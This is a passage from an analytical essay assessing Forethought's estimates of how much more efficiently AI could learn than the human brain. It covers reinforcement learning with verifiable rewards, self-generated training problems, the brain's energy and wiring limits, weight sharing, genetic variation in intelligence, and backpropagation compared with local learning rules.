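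A simple example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 1% of the problems and the trained model solves 50%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves 92% and the trained model still solves 50%.

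There are two main objections to this conclusion. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can guess a short numerical answer without solving the problem, especially given hundreds of attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 136,000 varied problems for over 2,000 steps, much longer than most earlier experiments. The trained model solved some types of problem that the original model had failed every time, and the gains were largest where the original model had been weakest.

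Some gains, however, involve very little learning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of the Qwen model trained with random marks still improved by 21 points on a mathematics test, compared with 29 points when the marks were correct. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random marks. Qwen evidently already had skills that almost any training of this type could bring out, so experiments on Qwen alone are weak evidence that RLVR teaches something.

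The limits of learning depend mostly on whether sharpening can be repeated. Each round of AlphaZero's training also only makes its network more likely to choose moves that its own search has found. It became superhuman because each improved network made the next search better. RLVR could work the same way if the model keeps trying varied approaches and keeps getting new problems at the edge of its ability. ProRL suggests that it can, but only for one small model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used over 400,000 chip-hours, found that performance in such training follows an S-shaped curve that levels off. Some improvements in method raised the level at which the curve flattens, while others only made the model reach it sooner.

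### One mark per attempt

A pass-or-fail mark contains at most one bit of information, and it reaches one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.08 bits when p is 1%. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, so the model learns at most one bit from 10,000 tokens of its own work, whereas human text can provide a few bits per token. Much of what text provides is useless detail, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, while the mark is about exactly what the developer wants. The gap of tens of thousands therefore overstates the disadvantage, but it is still probably large.

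John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) report in *LoRA Without Regret* that reinforcement learning got the same results when it could change only a tiny set of added parameters as when it could change the whole network. This suggests that the model learns little information from reinforcement learning, since so few parameters can hold it.

Wu found the same problem in Go, where the only feedback from a finished game is who won, and partly solved it with KataGo. The program also predicts the winning margin and who will own each point at the end. If it misjudges one corner, training can correct that error directly, whereas a loss alone doesn't show which of some 200 moves was responsible. Without these extra targets, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Grading each step of an argument could help language models in a similar way, but it is harder than checking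 the final answer.

### Problems that AI sets for itself

Training with checkers requires problems to check, and people have written only a limited number. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model both write and solve small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will output. Running the program gives the right answer. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is higher the more often it fails to solve it, but zero if it always fails or always succeeds. With no human-made problems in this stage of training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher on average in mathematics and programming than the best comparable models trained on tens of thousands of such problems. The starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

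The method deteriorates without an independent checker. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model sets mathematics problems and another solves them, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. Scores rose over three rounds, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%.

Formal mathematics avoids this, because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements and learned by trying to prove or disprove them. For the hardest questions at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it generated many variants of each and trained on them for days. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard. AI systems have since settled famous open problems, and Lean has checked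 some of the proofs. Where a subject has an exact checker that takes little compute to run, progress can therefore continue well beyond the best human examples. It is much less clear how far that extends to other subjects.

### Subjects without a checker

Skills that a model learns from automatically checked tasks transfer partly to other subjects. *SPIRAL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model only by having it play a simple form of poker against itself, and its scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests rose by over 8%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models in six areas and found that performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in ordinary training text, benefited from training in other areas. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved much less unless the model trained on them directly. Forethought's 2026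 essay on data still describes generalisation from reinforcement learning as fairly limited. If it stays limited, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of an AI researcher's job.

A language model can also do the marking. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model marks medical answers against criteria specific to each question. This raised scores by up to 28% compared with having the model give a single overall rating. The method extends training to subjects where experts can write down what a good answer contains, but the result depends on their criteria and how well the model applies them.

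In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI performance may plateau where there are no verifiable rewards. He thinks it isn't clear that current architectures and training environments would succeed in subjects where no algorithm can rate the output, even with unlimited effective compute. Software could then become many orders of magnitude more efficient while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

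Only part of AI research can be tested automatically. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but there is no such test for choosing which question to spend a year on. Ord's argument applies to current methods, and people do develop this kind of judgement from sparse, late feedback, so a plateau would not have to be permanent. To get past it, AI would need better learning algorithms, not just more computation.

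### Charging for the experience

Forethought's list of seven gains has no separate item for self-generated experience, and adding one would count the same improvement twice. The gain from longer training requires up to about 3,000 lifetimes of experience, far more than people can supply in any one field. The gain from better data requires examples of higher quality than people can produce. AI would get both kinds of data by generating its own experience, so these two gains already include the benefit.

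Generating the experience also requires computation, which the scaling law leaves out because it takes the data as given. In AlphaZero's training, updating the network took about 1.5e20 FLOP, 0.3% of the total, and nearly all the rest went into playing the games. The human lifetime anchor includes the computation for acting as well as learning, so a fair comparison has to count both for AI too.

As with constructed text, if the generating model is the same size as the one in training, generating k tokens for every training token multiplies total computation by 1 + k/3. The best balance between model size and data doesn't change, so this reduces the 4.7 OOMs that the scaling law gives for longer training by log₁₀(1 + k/3) OOMs.

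| Tokens generated per token learned from | Gain from longer training, in OOMs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 |

AlphaZero's ratio of playing to learning corresponds to a k of about 1,000. A language model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts and keeps only the correct solutions has a k of about 100. Both figures fall if developers reuse the data.

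If the same experience is also better than ordinary data, the compute used to generate it should be counted only once, against both gains together. The savings of 60 to 850 times in Go already account for this compute, since KataGo's total includes all the games it played.

Finding out who won a game of Go takes almost no compute, but testing an idea in AI research may require an experiment. If each experiment uses 1e20 FLOP, enough to train a language model of about 900 million parameters, ASARA's entire training budget of 1e28 FLOP would cover 100 million experiments. If each result is recorded only as a pass or fail, the results contain at most 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes. A good researcher learns much more than one bit from an experiment by studying how it failed, and AI would have to do the same to justify the compute.

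## Energy, growth and wiring limits on the brain

Longer training, better data and self-generated experience change what a learner learns from, while Forethought's other multipliers mostly change how it learns. The largest of these others, 3 to 100, is for freedom from the brain's physical constraints. Forethought lists three such constraints: slow signals, local changes to synapses, and the lack of weight sharing (using one set of connection strengths in many places). Local changes to synapses are a matter of learning rules, so this section covers how much a learner could gain from escaping the other two.

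Biology limits the brain in many other ways, but Forethought's estimate is about learning per FLOP on fixed hardware. Lifting a limit therefore adds nothing new to the estimate if it only gives the brain more FLOP or more experience.

| Limit on the brain | What lifting it would supply | Where Forethought's estimate counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and head size | More computation | Nowhere, since hardware is fixed |
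| Length of life | More experience | Shortage of data |
| Sleep | More hours of experience | Share of relevant data |
| Sensitive periods | Perhaps more learning per FLOP | Not listed |
| Energy cost of changing synapses | Slightly faster learning | Not listed |
| Slow signals | Mostly more computation per second | Physical constraints |
| Short-range wiring | Perhaps more learning per FLOP | Physical constraints |
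| No weight sharing | More learning per FLOP on some tasks | Physical constraints |

### Energy and growth

The adult brain runs on about 20 watts. As van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, point out, this is roughly 20% of the body's resting energy use, for an organ with 2% of its mass. Children's brains take a much larger share. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used brain scans to calculate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. At its peak in childhood, the brain's use equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism, or 43% of all the energy the body needs in a day. The body grows more slowly when the brain needs more, which may be why human childhood is so long. (Older figures in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental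 plasticity* have the share falling from birth, from 87% of resting metabolism in newborns to 44% at age five.)

More energy would support more neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that energy use per neuron varies by only 40%. If energy use per neuron stayed constant, a 200-watt brain would have ten times as many neurons as a human brain and perform about ten times as many FLOP. With the same experience, it would probably learn less per FLOP than a human brain, which already has too little data for its size.

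Head size at birth also limits the brain. According to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, a newborn's brain is about a third of its adult volume and reaches adult size at around age six. A wider birth canal would allow a larger brain or an earlier start, which would allow more computation.

People sleep for about a third of their lives, so a learner that could skip sleep without loss would learn 1.5 times as much per FLOP. But Forethought's factor of 3 for relevant data already includes this gain.

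Sensitive periods are a more plausible source of waste. Children usually pick up the sounds and grammar of a language more easily than adults, although an adult's brain has plenty of computation available. Synapse density peaks at the age of two or three and then falls. A brain that stayed as changeable as a toddler's might learn some things faster, but it might also overwrite more of what it had already learned. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they lower the learning rate late in training. Nobody has measured how much staying that changeable would help, and Forethought doesn't count it.

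### The cost of changing synapses

Most of a neuron's energy goes on signalling. *Postsynaptic Potential Energy as Determinant of Synaptic Plasticity* puts the split at 44% for transmission at synapses, 16% for firing spikes, 15% for maintaining the resting voltage, and 25% for housekeeping. Changing the strength of synapses takes much less, about 4 to 11% of the energy used for fast excitatory transmission. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* gives a similar figure for humans and macaques, at most 1 to 10% of the energy used for electrical signalling, unless synapses are implausibly noisy.

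That small share could still limit how much a brain stores. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) describes an experiment in which fruit flies that had formed long-term memories died about 20% sooner than other flies once their food ran out. Van Rossum and Pache estimate that flies use 10 millijoules to learn each bit. If humans needed the same energy per bit and the brain used half a watt to change synapses, it could store 50 bits per second, or about 6 gigabytes in 30 years. Nobody knows whether the fly figure applies to people, but it suggests that natural selection would have favoured using less energy on learning.

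Using less energy seems to do little harm to learning. Van Rossum and Pache trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted how many connections changed. The standard method adjusts every connection after every example, which wastes a lot of energy when the network is much larger than the task requires. Changing only the connections with the largest corrections saved a great deal of energy, and learning took only slightly longer.

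In their results with the standard method, a network with 100 times as many hidden units needed about a third as many examples, but it made about 30 times as many changes to its connections. A brain with enough energy to change every synapse would learn somewhat more from each experience, but it would need far more computation.

### Slow signals

In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best its hardware allows. He reports that nerve fibres carry signals at up to 100 metres per second and that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, both around a million times slower than in a computer chip. In the shortest time between two spikes, a signal can therefore travel about 10 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain. A signal in a computer also travels about 10 centimetres per clock cycle, so relative to their operating speeds,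 distance is no greater an obstacle in the brain than in a computer.

Faster nerves and neurons would mainly allow more steps per second, which means more FLOP. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a sudden intelligence explosion, argues that speed also saves FLOP, because a designer can build intelligence with fewer total operations if they can follow one another quickly. For example, finding a name in an alphabetical list of 1,023 takes at most ten comparisons if each can depend on the last, but a machine that had to find it in a single step would need to make all 1,023 at once.

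Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a machine doing one thing at a time would waste nearly all of a modern chip's 100 billion transistors. He adds that the most successful AI systems are highly parallel, and that transformers pass information through fewer successive steps than the brain does. The name-search example is still correct, but slow neurons limit the number of steps per second, and a person can spend hours on a problem. The savings should be greatest for tasks that need an answer within a second or so, and such tasks are a small part of learning to do research.

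### What weight sharing saves

In a convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, a small filter slides across the picture to detect a feature such as an edge. If the filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and the picture is 32 × 32 pixels, the network uses the same nine weights at each of the 1,024 positions. In a locally connected network, each position has its own nine weights. In a fully connected network, each of the 1,024 outputs has a separate weight for every pixel.

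| Type of layer | Weights to learn | Multiplications per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Locally connected | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| Convolutional | 9 | 9,216 |

Transformers share weights too, by applying the same matrices to every token. The brain's visual system is more like the locally connected network. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) notes that short-range connections are biologically realistic, but that there is no evidence that many neurons keep their weights precisely equal.

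Sharing weights saves computation only if it lets the network learn from fewer pictures, because, as the table shows, it doesn't reduce the computation for each picture. Without sharing, what the network learns from a cat in the top left corner doesn't help it recognize cats in the bottom right.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) proves how large this saving can be on a simplified task. Each picture consists of k patches of d pixels. One randomly chosen patch contains a pattern or its negative, and the rest contain noise. The network must identify which version is present. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a convolutional network needs about k + d examples, a locally connected one at least k × d, and a fully connected one at least k² × d. For 100 patches of 100 pixels, these formulas give 200, 10,000 and 1,000,000 examples.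 Weight sharing therefore reduces the data and computation needed by a factor of about 50.

Weight sharing gives this saving only if the pattern can appear anywhere. It gives no benefit on the task that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020), where the answer depends on a short run of neighbouring inputs.

Real photographs fall in between. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, trained both kinds of network on three standard collections of small images. Without weight sharing, accuracy fell by 7 to 9 percentage points. They tried to recover the lost accuracy by showing the locally connected network several shifted copies of each picture, much as eye movements shift an image across the retina.

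| Training of the locally connected network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.4 | −9.4 | −9.0 |
| 4 shifted copies of each picture | −5.4 | −7.1 | −6.7 |
| 16 shifted copies | −3.3 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Weights averaged after every batch | −0.8 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
| Weights averaged after every 100 batches | −6.3 | −6.4 | −1.5 |

(Each figure is the difference in accuracy from a convolutional network, in percentage points.)

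Sixteen copies take about 16 times the computation and still leave a gap. Each doubling closed the gap by 1 to 1.5 points, so at that rate the locally connected network would need roughly 70 to 300 times the computation to catch up. This estimate probably overstates the value of weight sharing, because the network learns less from a shifted copy than from a new picture. But it shows that a factor near 100 is possible for vision.

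The last two rows show results for a way a brain might get the same benefit. Pogodin and colleagues propose that connections between neighbouring neurons could bring their weights closer together during pauses similar to sleep. In their experiments, they instead set groups of weights directly to their average, which almost closed the gap when done after every batch of pictures. The benefit was much smaller on two of the three collections when the pauses came only every 100 batches, so one night's sleep after a whole day of seeing might not do much. Nobody has shown that brains use this method. If they do, some of the gain from weight sharing is already part of human learning.

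The brain can also reuse its weights more easily, by processing inputs one after another. A person reads one word at a time, and each word passes through the same synapses, so anything the reader learns from one word is available for the next. A transformer in training processes thousands of words at once, so it needs the same weights in thousands of places. For language and reasoning, which matter most to an AI researcher, the brain may therefore lose very little by not sharing weights across space.

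### Short-range wiring

Long connections in the brain use a lot of energy. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the human cortex spends 3.5 watts on long-distance communication and only 0.1 watts on computation. Evolution therefore strongly favored keeping most connections short. In a transformer, by contrast, the computation for each word can directly use information from any earlier word in the text, however far back.

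This might make transformers better at some kinds of learning, but no one has measured how much people would gain from longer wiring. In vision, short connections are an advantage. In the task of Lahoti and colleagues, the fully connected network can represent everything the locally connected one can, but it needs far more examples because it has to learn which pixels belong together. A designer without the brain's constraints could use long connections only where they help. The gain would then come from choosing the wiring well, and evolution has already done a good deal of that.

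### Scarcity in brains and in chips

The brain's tight energy budget may have improved its algorithm. According to Li and van Rossum, researchers attribute features such as sparse coding, in which only a few neurons fire at a time, to the need to save energy. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* argues that unreliable synapses, which often fail to pass on a signal, save energy and help a network learn new things without losing old ones. Removing the energy limit would remove the pressure that produced these features, though an AI designer could choose to keep them.

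Chips are limited by the need to move data. In the brain, each synapse both stores a connection strength and computes with it, whereas most chips keep their weights in separate memory. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, over 60,000 times as much. At 20 watts and 1e15 FLOP per second, the brain also uses 20 femtojoules per FLOP, but that figure covers all of its energy use, including communication.

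To avoid this problem, a chip has to use each weight many times after fetching it. Cannell says a high-end AI chip can perform 1e15 FLOP per second but only about 1e12 memory operations per second, so it has to perform about 1,000 FLOP for each number it fetches to run at full capacity. A network that learned from one experience at a time, as a brain does, would perform only two FLOP per weight for each prediction, leaving more than 99% of the chip's capacity idle. Weight sharing is therefore partly an adaptation to the limits of chips.

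Sparse activity is also hard to exploit on a chip built for dense arithmetic, which includes every number in the calculation. Cannell puts the brain at about 1e14 sparse operations per second, and estimates that a GPU would need perhaps 1e16 dense FLOP per second to do the same work. If he is right, running the brain's algorithm on today's chips would take ten times the computing rate assumed in the human lifetime anchor, before any gain from escaping biological limits. Forethought allows for offsets of this kind but doesn't estimate their size.

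### Whether the brain is already close to efficient

Cannell argues more broadly that if the brain is near the practical limits of computation, AI that matches it will already have used up most of the room for improvement, making a sudden explosion less likely. He estimates that the brain uses about 30 times less energy than a 2021 GPU for similar throughput (about 15 times less if the brain uses 20 watts rather than his figure of 10), and that it is within about one order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limits for its size.

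*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, disputes the physics in Cannell's argument. Cannell assumes that a synapse does the analog equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, which would take at least about 6,000 electronvolts. DaemonicSigil replies that a digital multiplication could physically be done with less than 0.32 electronvolts, and that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. At 10 watts and 1e14 operations per second, the brain uses about 600,000 electronvolts per operation, which is 100 times Cannell's minimum for a multiplication and about 2 million times DaemonicSigil's figure.

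Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose energy whenever they erase a bit or send one down a wire, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. The two therefore disagree more about whether anyone will build unconventional computers than about physics.

Experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted also emphasised different points. David Wolpert said in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the brain's huge energy costs are a reason to presume that evolution has highly optimised it. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the minimum energy needed to erase bits. Both could be right, since evolution can only optimise within the limits of what cells can do.

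None of this is much evidence about software. A machine can use very little energy on each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than the task needs. Commenters on DaemonicSigil's post made this objection, and Cannell acknowledged that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative".

According to that argument, evolution explored a vast range of neural circuits and found similar solutions in separate lineages, and AI researchers then rediscovered them, so a design that is many OOMs better would have to be very hard to find. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden jump, but a weaker one about the ultimate limits. Primates, whales and elephants all had to evolve brains from the same slow, energy-hungry cells. We would expect similar constraints to produce similar solutions, so the similarity can't show how well a learner could do without those constraints.

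### How much of the 3 to 100 remains

Of the constraints considered here, weight sharing has the best evidence, and that evidence comes from vision. Suppose that vision and the other senses take half of the brain's computation. Even if weight sharing freed up all of that computation, the brain would have only twice as much for everything else. A larger gain would require weight sharing or longer wiring to help with abstract thought too, which is possible, but no measurements support it.

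AI systems already have both freedoms, yet Forethought assumes that ASARA will learn 2 to 6 OOMs less per FLOP than a person. The multiplier therefore depends on a learner that nobody has built, one with the brain's strengths but not its constraints. Such a learner might be much better than either the brain or existing AI systems, but some of the brain's strengths may depend on sparse activity and local memory, which chips handle badly.

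A factor of 1 to 10 for wiring and weight sharing alone is easier to defend than 3 to 100. The low end is 1 because the limits of chips may cancel the gain, and the high end is 10 because there may be benefits outside the senses. A factor of 100 would have to come mostly from better learning rules.

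## Better learning rules than the ones evolution found

Forethought gives three reasons to expect that AI could learn by better rules than the brain does. First, people with similar brains differ a lot in ability, so small design changes seem to matter (an estimated 3 to 10 times gain in learning efficiency). Second, synapses change using only local information, while AI systems can calculate a useful change for every weight in a network. This is part of the estimated 3 to 100 times gain from removing the brain's physical constraints. Third, evolution has no foresight, so it may have missed fundamental improvements (an estimated 3 to 30 times gain).

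### Combining favourable gene variants

Thousands of gene variants affect intelligence. Even the largest known effect accounts for less than 0.05% of the variation between people, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025). Everyone inherits a mixture of favourable and unfavourable variants, so a person with only favourable ones might be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

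Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence. In a simple version of his model, each has a 10% chance of being unfavourable, so an average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation (SD) of √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 30. A person with 900 is therefore about 3 SDs above average, and a person with none would be 33 SDs above. An SD is 15 IQ points, so Forethought's gain of 100 points is 6.7 SDs, which would require removing about 200 of the 1,000 unfavourable variants.

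Hsu's own figure is about 100 SDs, because his rougher calculation ignores how rare the unfavourable variants are. His estimate of 10,000 variants is uncertain, since the noise in his data was larger than the signal. But the result grows only with the square root of that number, so with 1,000 variants the best possible person would still be more than 10 SDs above average.

Breeders have achieved changes of this size. After more than 100 generations of selection, the maize strains with the most and the least oil differ by 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

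*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates the IQ gain from selecting among human embryos. It assumes that genetic differences between embryos of the same parents have a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 points. Choosing the best of 1,000 would add 24.3. Larger gains need several generations, and the paper estimates that choosing the best of ten for ten generations would add less than 130 points. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes how repeated cycles in a laboratory could fit those generations into a fraction of one human childhood.

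Later work has lowered the estimate for a single generation. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives an upper limit of 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, because the common variants in his analysis explain only about a third of the variation in scores. The genetic score that Lin and Plomin used explains 12% of the variation at age 25, which by the same arithmetic gives under 6 points. Some of that prediction comes from the effect of parents' genes on the home rather than from the child's own genes. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* (2024) found that a cognitive genetic score predicted school achievement over a third less well when comparing siblings. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) also found weaker genetic effects on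 IQ after accounting for parents' genes.

These corrections limit how well anyone can identify the right variants. That matters a great deal to prospective parents but much less to Forethought's argument, which depends only on the variants existing.

### Far outside the observed range

The calculation assumes that small effects keep adding up. Hsu explains why they appear to do so in the population even if genes interact strongly. If two unfavourable variants each occur in 10% of people, only 1% have both, so interactions between them contribute little to the differences between people. This is also a reason for caution, because we can't learn what certain combinations do from a population in which they hardly ever occur.

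Lin and Plomin looked for a bend in the relationship between genetic score and ability and found none, but their test could easily miss one that matters here. Suppose each additional SD of genetic score helped a little less than the last, and the benefit stopped completely at 7 SDs. Within the normal range, the bend would explain only about 1% as much variation as the straight line does, or 0.1% of the variation in ability. Lin and Plomin report only that any such effect was not significant and explained less than 1%.

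*Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), which models the editing of disease genes, raises a more biological problem. Most variants affect several traits, so an embryo edited for a very large change in one of them might not survive. A learning algorithm has no liver or immune system to damage, so many of these side effects wouldn't carry over to software. Trade-offs within the brain might carry over, for example if the variants that help with mathematics made it harder to judge people.

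Forethought couldn't count the gain from higher intelligence if cleverer people simply had bigger brains, because the gain would then come from more computation. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores in 13,608 British adults. At that correlation, people 6.7 SDs above average in intelligence would be about 1.3 SDs above average in brain volume, which is only 13% larger if one SD is about 10%.

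Serious genetic damage explains little of the variation either. Malawsky and colleagues confirm that rare damaging variants lower children's IQ, but cite an estimate that such variants account for only 1% of the variation in adult IQ. Most of the variation must come from something else. It could be the learning rule, but it could also be wiring, attention or motivation.

### From IQ points to computation

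Brain volume provides a rough check on Forethought's figure of 30 IQ points per doubling of computation. Doubling brain volume is an increase of about 7 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.19 between volume and IQ, that would add 21 points, if larger brains cause higher scores and the trend continues that far. At 21 points per doubling, a 100-point gain is equivalent to 28 times as much computation, instead of 10 times.

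How fast people learn is another check. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 27 datasets from students practising with educational software and reported an "astonishing regularity" in their learning rates. According to The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, the fastest quarter of students gained 2.6 percentage points of accuracy per attempt, about 1.5 times the 1.7 points gained by the slowest quarter. They differed more in where they started, at 75% and 55% accuracy. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali's *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* found the same pattern in over 15,000 students, and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) found it in university chemistry.

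*Learning Rate Differences Exist* argues that the ratio is really 2, because raising accuracy is harder when it is already high. It also objects that the method treats all differences in starting knowledge as unrelated to learning speed, although fast learners would naturally know more at the start. Lee, Lichand and colleagues (2026) show in *The "Astonishing Regularity" Revisited* that the estimates also depend on how many attempts each student made.

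Brains of similar size do about the same computation per hour, so someone who learns more per attempt also learns more per FLOP. The 25th and 75th percentiles are 1.35 SDs apart. If the learning speeds at those percentiles differ by a ratio of 1.5, extending that ratio over 6.7 SDs gives a factor of 7. A ratio of 2 gives about 30. But learning speed is not the same as IQ, and with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the factors would fall to about 3 and 6. They could be even lower for some kinds of learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) found no stable differences in how fast people unconsciously learned sequences of movements, though the same people differed in working memory.

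Another passage in Forethought's paper implies a much larger figure. It cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million times more effective compute would put AI above the best human expert by three times the gap between the best and the median expert (along with providing many more and faster copies). In a field of 2,000 people, the best is a little over 3 SDs above the median, so a million-fold increase adds about 10 SDs. At that rate, 6.7 SDs are equivalent to about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of 1.

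The range of 3 to 10 is therefore reasonable if learning speed is the right measure, and these checks make it one of the better-supported items on the list. But the conversion is so uncertain that the top of the range could be far too low.

### How backpropagation assigns credit

A network learns from a mistake by changing its weights, and nearly all modern AI uses backpropagation to determine which ones to change. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights in a row, 2 and 3, to give an output of 6, and the right answer is 5. Increasing the second weight by a small amount raises the output by twice that amount, because the signal reaching it is 2. Increasing the first weight raises the output by three times the increase, because the second weight multiplies the change. The output is too high, so both weights should fall, the first by 1.5 times as much as the second.

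Backpropagation calculates such a correction for every weight in a single backward pass. Testing a small change to each weight in turn would take one prediction per weight, or a billion for a network with a billion weights.

In the example, the correct change to the first weight depends on the value of the second. A synapse has no known way to detect the strength of one further along the path. It can respond to the activity of the two cells it connects and to chemical signals such as dopamine, which reach many synapses at once and carry little detail.

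A local rule can work reasonably well despite this, because it only has to change the weights in roughly the right direction. The handicap would be severe if the brain learned only by trying random changes and checking whether performance improved. If a local rule's changes are at an angle θ to the direction that backpropagation finds, then in the simplest case each small step makes cos²θ times as much progress. At 60 degrees, learning takes four times as many steps. For it to take 100 times as many, the angle must be 84 degrees, which is close to changing the weights at random.

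### Local rules at scale

Researchers have designed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use. In feedback alignment, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2016, the error travels back through fixed random connections, so no synapse needs information about another's strength. The forward weights gradually adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. The method matched backpropagation at recognizing handwritten digits.

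Feedback alignment did much worse on harder tasks. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* tested it and similar rules on ImageNet photographs. A network with local connections misclassified 71% of them when it learned by backpropagation and 93% when it learned by feedback alignment. Other biologically motivated rules did even worse.

Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) closed most of the gap with backpropagation by making a small change. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, they let the feedback connections learn too, using only local signals, until they roughly matched the forward ones. On ImageNet, their networks came close to backpropagation's accuracy.

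Language models are a harder test. Filipovich and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, trained transformers with a simplified form of feedback alignment that takes less computation per step. They found no compute budget at which this saving made up for the worse results. Innocenti and colleagues (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of over 100 layers with predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next and changes its weights to reduce its errors. But they tested it only on simple image classification, and predictive coding usually has to let the network settle before each weight change, which takes extra computation on ordinary chips.

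On current evidence, backpropagation is at least as good as any local learning rule that researchers have tried on large networks. This doesn't show that it is better than the brain's rule, because nobody knows what that rule is.

### Whether the brain's rule is worse

Geoffrey Hinton helped to popularise backpropagation and spent years looking for a version the brain could use. In 2023 he suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He argued that large language models know far more than any one person, although they have perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

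Another possible explanation is that the brain has little experience for its size, so it needs a learning rule that gets as much as possible out of each experience, even if it wastes connections. People are still well ahead of AI in how much they learn from each experience.

Song and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, propose one way the brain's learning rule could be better than backpropagation. They imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect the smell of salmon less, although the salmon are still there. In their alternative, the network first settles into the activity it should have had, then changes its weights to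 make that activity more likely, which leaves the expectation of salmon intact. In their simulations, this method learned better than backpropagation from small amounts of data and when it had to learn one thing after another.

Nobody has shown that this advantage survives in a large language model, but it still weakens the claim that non-local updates are a gain over the brain. Today's AI systems also weaken that claim, because they already use non-local updates and still need far more data than people do. A factor of 1 to 4 seems fair, where 4 corresponds to a brain whose updates are 60 degrees off. Multiplying this by the 1 to 10 for wiring and weight sharing gives 1 to 40 for all the physical constraints.

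### Evolution as a designer

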